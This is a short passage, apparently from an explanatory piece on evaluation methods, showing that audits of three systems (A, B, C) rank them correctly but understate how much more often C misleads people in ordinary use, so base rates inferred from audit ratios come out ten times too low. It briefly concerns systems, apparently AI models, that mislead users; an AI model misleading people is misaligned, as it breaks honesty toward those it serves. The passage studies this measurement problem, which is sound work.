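C is the worst in both sources, followed by B and then A, so the rank correlation is 1. But someone who had only the audit would think C was three times as bad as A, when in ordinary use C misleads people 30 times as often. If researchers used A's ratio to convert C's audit rate into a base rate, they would get 0.06%, a tenth of the true figure.
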